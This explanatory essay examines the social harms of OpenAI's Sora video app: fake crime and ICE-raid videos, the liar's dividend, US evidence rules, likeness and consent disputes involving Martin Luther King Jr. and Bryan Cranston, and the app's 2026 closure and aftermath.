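Critics of Petersson's clip feared that fake security footage could get an innocent person accused of a crime, and that a guilty person could escape blame by calling real footage fake. Over the following months, reporters mostly documented other harms. Videos of invented immigration raids deceived people on Facebook, clips of Martin Luther King Jr. offended his daughter, and the actor Bryan Cranston appeared in videos he had not agreed to.

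### Framing the innocent and excusing the guilty

Drew Harwell, a reporter at The Washington Post, responded to the clip sarcastically on the social network Bluesky, writing that OpenAI's employees were very excited about how well their tool could fake crimes and "have definitely thought through all the implications of this". Tangermann, who quoted the post, warned of a future in which anybody could easily frame someone else.

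Tangermann also recalled that police in St. Louis used facial recognition software to build a case against an innocent 29-year-old father of four, despite a warning not to rely on the software alone. The case, which was later dismissed, involved a mistaken match rather than a fake video, but it shows how much trouble bad evidence can cause before a trial.

A fake can also ruin someone's reputation even if the police are never involved. Alice Marwick, research director at the institute Data & Society, spoke on KQED's *Deepfake Videos Just Got More Realistic…and More Dangerous*, a radio programme that used the Altman clip as its opening example. She said that hearing someone was arrested for drunk driving is one thing, but seeing what looks like video proof is "another thing entirely". Aaron Rodericks, Bluesky's head of trust and safety, said in NPR's *Sora gives deepfakes 'a publicist and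 a distribution deal.'* (2025) that people who once had to spread a rumour about an immigrant or a politician could now make a believable video of it.

OpenAI tightened Sora's filters in the days after launch, and NPR reported that outlandish videos of celebrities had become harder to make. But prompts for videos of someone being arrested still worked.

The opposite fear is that guilty people could pass off real footage as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. One person who saw the Altman clip joked that every defence lawyer now had "a pre-written motion" against video evidence. A real shoplifter could benefit without making a deepfake, as long as people had seen the video of Altman stealing a graphics card and knew the theft never happened.

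Daisy Soderberg-Rivkin, a former trust and safety manager at TikTok, told NPR that she was less worried about a deepfake swinging an election than about "a baseline erosion of trust". That erosion is harder to measure than the effect of a single hoax, because no particular video causes it.

Framing someone with fake footage works best when viewers believe what they see, while the liar's dividend depends on viewers having learned to doubt it. Both dangers can still exist together, because people may well accept the footage that suits them and dismiss the rest.

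### What a court would ask

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, anyone who offers a video in a US federal court must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what they say it is. A witness might testify that the video matches what they saw, or someone who runs the cameras might explain how the system records and stores its footage.

This would make Petersson's clip hard to use in a trial, because somebody would have to lie about where it came from and Altman's lawyers could ask Target for the original recording. A guilty shoplifter would also find it hard to pass off real footage as fake, because the shop could produce the recording and explain its origin. But the threshold for admitting a video is fairly low. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find it genuine, and the jury then decides whether to believe it.

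In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for public comment. The rule would apply the reliability test for expert witnesses to some machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. It would cover evidence such as a program's analysis of data, but it wouldn't settle whether a security video is a deepfake.

The committee behind the proposal also drafted a rule on deepfakes but kept it in reserve instead of publishing it for comment. Under that draft, a person who called a video fake would first have to produce some evidence. The other side would then have to show that the video was more likely genuine than not. This would weaken the liar's dividend in court, since pointing out that Sora exists would not be enough to challenge a video. None of these rules would bind employers, schools or social media users.

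### The case for releasing Sora

Solomon Messing, who studies social media and politics at New York University, told NPR that researchers had been "collectively panicked" about deepfakes a couple of years earlier, but that few of the videos had gained traction and society had not decayed. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster. Even so, Messing was "sort of speechless" at the quality of Sora's videos and thought that people might be entering an era in which seeing was no longer believing.

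OpenAI researchers John Hallman and Boaz Barak voiced both worry and support when the app came out. Three former employees told NPR that the launch had not surprised them. One feared that companies would bend their safety rules as they competed over AI video. Another thought OpenAI was right to try to dominate the market and argued that "someone else would have" released such an app if OpenAI had not.

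This has some merit, because Google already had Veo 3 and Meta had just launched Vibes, a feed of AI videos. But NPR also noted that personalised AI videos only took off with Sora. Somebody else might have popularised them later, or with stricter rules about likenesses.

OpenAI officially argued that society needed time to adapt. In *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, Peebles said the company wanted to "co-evolve society with the technology" instead of "dropping bombshells on the world" after a big breakthrough. He expected copies of people to eventually live in Sora, carry out tasks and report back, and he wanted people to work out the rules before then.

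The Altman clip is a fair example of what Peebles had in mind. It used a harmless joke with a misspelt shop sign to show many people that software could fake security footage. Someone who remembers it may be slower to believe a malicious fake, but the same knowledge adds to the liar's dividend. Gradual release can prepare people for fakes, but the experiment with labelled AI videos suggested that it's hard to do this without making them more suspicious of everything else.

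Jason Koebler, a co-founder of 404 Media, called Sora "a little wholesome" on KQED's programme because he knew that everything in the app was fake. On Instagram, which mixed real and fake videos, he had to work out which was which. Viewers lost that certainty whenever someone downloaded a Sora video and posted it elsewhere.

### Who was deceived

The clearest evidence of deception comes from 404 Media's *AI-Generated Sora Videos of ICE Raids Are Wildly Viral on Facebook*. A Facebook account called "USA Journey 897" posted a series of fake videos of raids by ICE, the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants. One video, in which officers lead Latino Walmart employees to a bus, had 4 million views and 1,900 comments.

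The video had the same weakness as Petersson's clip. An officer's patch read "POICE", the lettering on the bus was garbled, and one man's legs passed through each other as he walked. Some commenters noticed, but others discussed the raid as if it had happened. One asked, "Walmart doesn't do paperwork before they hire you?" Another commenter wrote "Take the baby too" under a different video, in which an officer separates a screaming mother from her baby.

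The account had laid text over the three places where Sora put its watermark, so it didn't need a removal tool. 404 Media identified Sora as the source from the position of the text and the style of the videos, and by making very similar ones with Sora.

The video had four million views, but many viewers must have scrolled past or realised that it was fake, and comments are a poor guide to what the rest believed. Still, the raid videos were better suited to deception than the Altman clip, because nobody could recognise the people in them, real raids were in the news, and the account's captions and text gave viewers no reason to think of Sora.

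The raid videos come closest to the false evidence that critics feared, but the detained workers were invented, so the videos did not accuse any identifiable person. Any harm to reputations was to Latino workers in general, and perhaps to Walmart. Rodericks had warned about fake evidence against "identity groups or individuals", and the videos fit the part about identity groups.

Neither Tangermann nor Rodericks described a case in which someone had used Sora footage to accuse a real person of a crime. Public Citizen's *Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model* (2025), a letter with a long list of complaints that the consumer group sent to Altman on 10 November, did not describe one either. Such cases may still exist. Reporters might never hear about a fake video that got a pupil suspended or a shop worker dismissed, and the people involved might not know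 that it was made with Sora.

Public Citizen cited a test in which NewsGuard got Sora to make convincing news-style videos for 16 of 20 false claims, including Russian disinformation and invented police actions. In the first days after its release, NPR also got Sora to make a fake address by President Nixon about a staged moon landing. These tests show that Sora would readily make misleading videos for people who asked, but they did not measure how many such videos spread or how many viewers believed them.

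Evidence for the liar's dividend is weaker still. In *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress* (Field, 2026), Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights group Witness, said that Sora had made it normal for people to be unsure about what they saw, "whether it's casual comedy" or "conflict footage from Iran". This plausibly describes lost trust, but it is one expert's judgement, and it isn't an example of a guilty person getting away with something by claiming that real evidence was AI-generated.

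### Insult and missing consent

The videos of Martin Luther King Jr. caused a different kind of harm. His daughter Bernice King objected that they were demeaning, writing on X that many of them "never rose to the level of free speech" and "were foolishness." Deception was not the main problem, since hardly anyone could have mistaken the videos for recent footage of a man who died in 1968.

OpenAI's consent rule had not protected Martin Luther King Jr. because it allowed videos of historical figures. In October 2025 the company paused depictions of him and issued a joint statement with his estate (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*). OpenAI still saw a free speech interest in depicting historical figures, but it now let estates and authorised representatives ask for a likeness to be left out of Sora. It was unclear whether each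 family would have to make its own request.

Cranston is alive and had not made his likeness available, so the rule should have protected him from the start, but he appeared in Sora videos anyway. On 20 October OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and promised stronger safeguards. The harm to Cranston was the use of his likeness without his consent, and it would have been the same if the videos had been flattering and every viewer had known they were fake.

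In both cases OpenAI acted only after people with influence had complained. AP (2026) wrote that an outcry from family estates and the actors' union forced the crackdown. Two large talent agencies had also withdrawn their clients from Sora, and one called the app "exploitation, not innovation". People without such representation had to rely on the report button.

Sora users also made fake crime videos of the boxer and influencer Jake Paul, including one in which police confront him over a hit-and-run that never happened. Like Altman, Paul had opened his cameo to everyone, and he joined in by posting a fake video of himself having a meltdown at a Starbucks. He was also an investor in OpenAI, according to Rosenberg in *Forgiveness Before Permission*. His good humour, like Altman's, is therefore poor evidence of how other people would react to a fake arrest.

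Public Citizen wanted OpenAI to withdraw Sora 2 completely, including the version for developers. As examples of misused likenesses, its letter cited Cranston's case, the videos of dead celebrities and the fetish clips of women who had made their cameos available to other users. It also said that researchers had got past the safeguards against impersonation within 24 hours of the launch. These problems call for different remedies, though the letter treated them all as failures of one system. Better identity checks might have helped Cranston but would not have helped the women, who had passed those checks themselves.

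Most US states, but not all, recognise some right of publicity, which lets people object when others exploit their likeness. Rosenberg pointed to the NO FAKES Act, a bill proposed in Congress to protect people against AI-generated content that uses their likeness without consent. Such a law would apply most directly to cases like Cranston's, and much less to the immigration videos, which showed no real people.

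### Why Sora closed

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, reportedly because of cost, particularly the computing power that the videos used. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company was short of processing power and wanted to save its chips for other products.

Downloads of the app had also fallen 45% by January. Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license more than 200 characters for AI video, but that deal ended with the closure, and Axios reported that no money had changed hands.

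There is little sign that the harms led OpenAI to shut down Sora. The company had published new safety measures for the app only the day before, which would be odd if it had concluded that Sora was too dangerous to run. Gregory told Field that he was not sorry to see Sora go, but he was angry that things changed for business reasons and not because of the damage. "The consequences will reverberate even if the app is gone," he said.

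The app and website closed on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the end date for the API, which developers used to put Sora in their own products.

In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*, which opened with a reference to "all the great Sam Altman memes", reported that OpenAI was in talks to bring the model back with a start-up founded by Peebles, the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sujay Jaswa, a former finance chief of Dropbox. According to a Chinese summary of the report, 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), the start-up would adapt Sora for professional film-makers, rather than for another social app, and give OpenAI shares in return. They had not settled whether the start-up would get the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone needs to run the model independently.

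### Altman's likeness after Sora

Deepfakes of Altman continued after the app shut down. In early November 2026 Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, posted one on Instagram to promote Muse, Meta's AI agent. It shows a video call between Wang, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, Altman and Muse's furry mascot, Jolly. Altman is dressed as Jolly, with his face painted to match. The caption presents the call as a meeting about OpenAI's product strategy.

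The post carried an AI label, as Meta's rules required for videos of people. Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton pointed to the label and said Altman had made his face available for AI videos when OpenAI launched Sora, according to Punto Informatico's *Alexandr Wang di Meta pubblica un deepfake di Sam Altman*.

This is a weak argument. Altman had given permission to users of OpenAI's app, where he could delete any video of himself. He could not delete a rival's advertisement on Instagram, and OpenAI's app had been closed for six months. If Altman had agreed to this clip, Clayton would presumably have mentioned it. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment.
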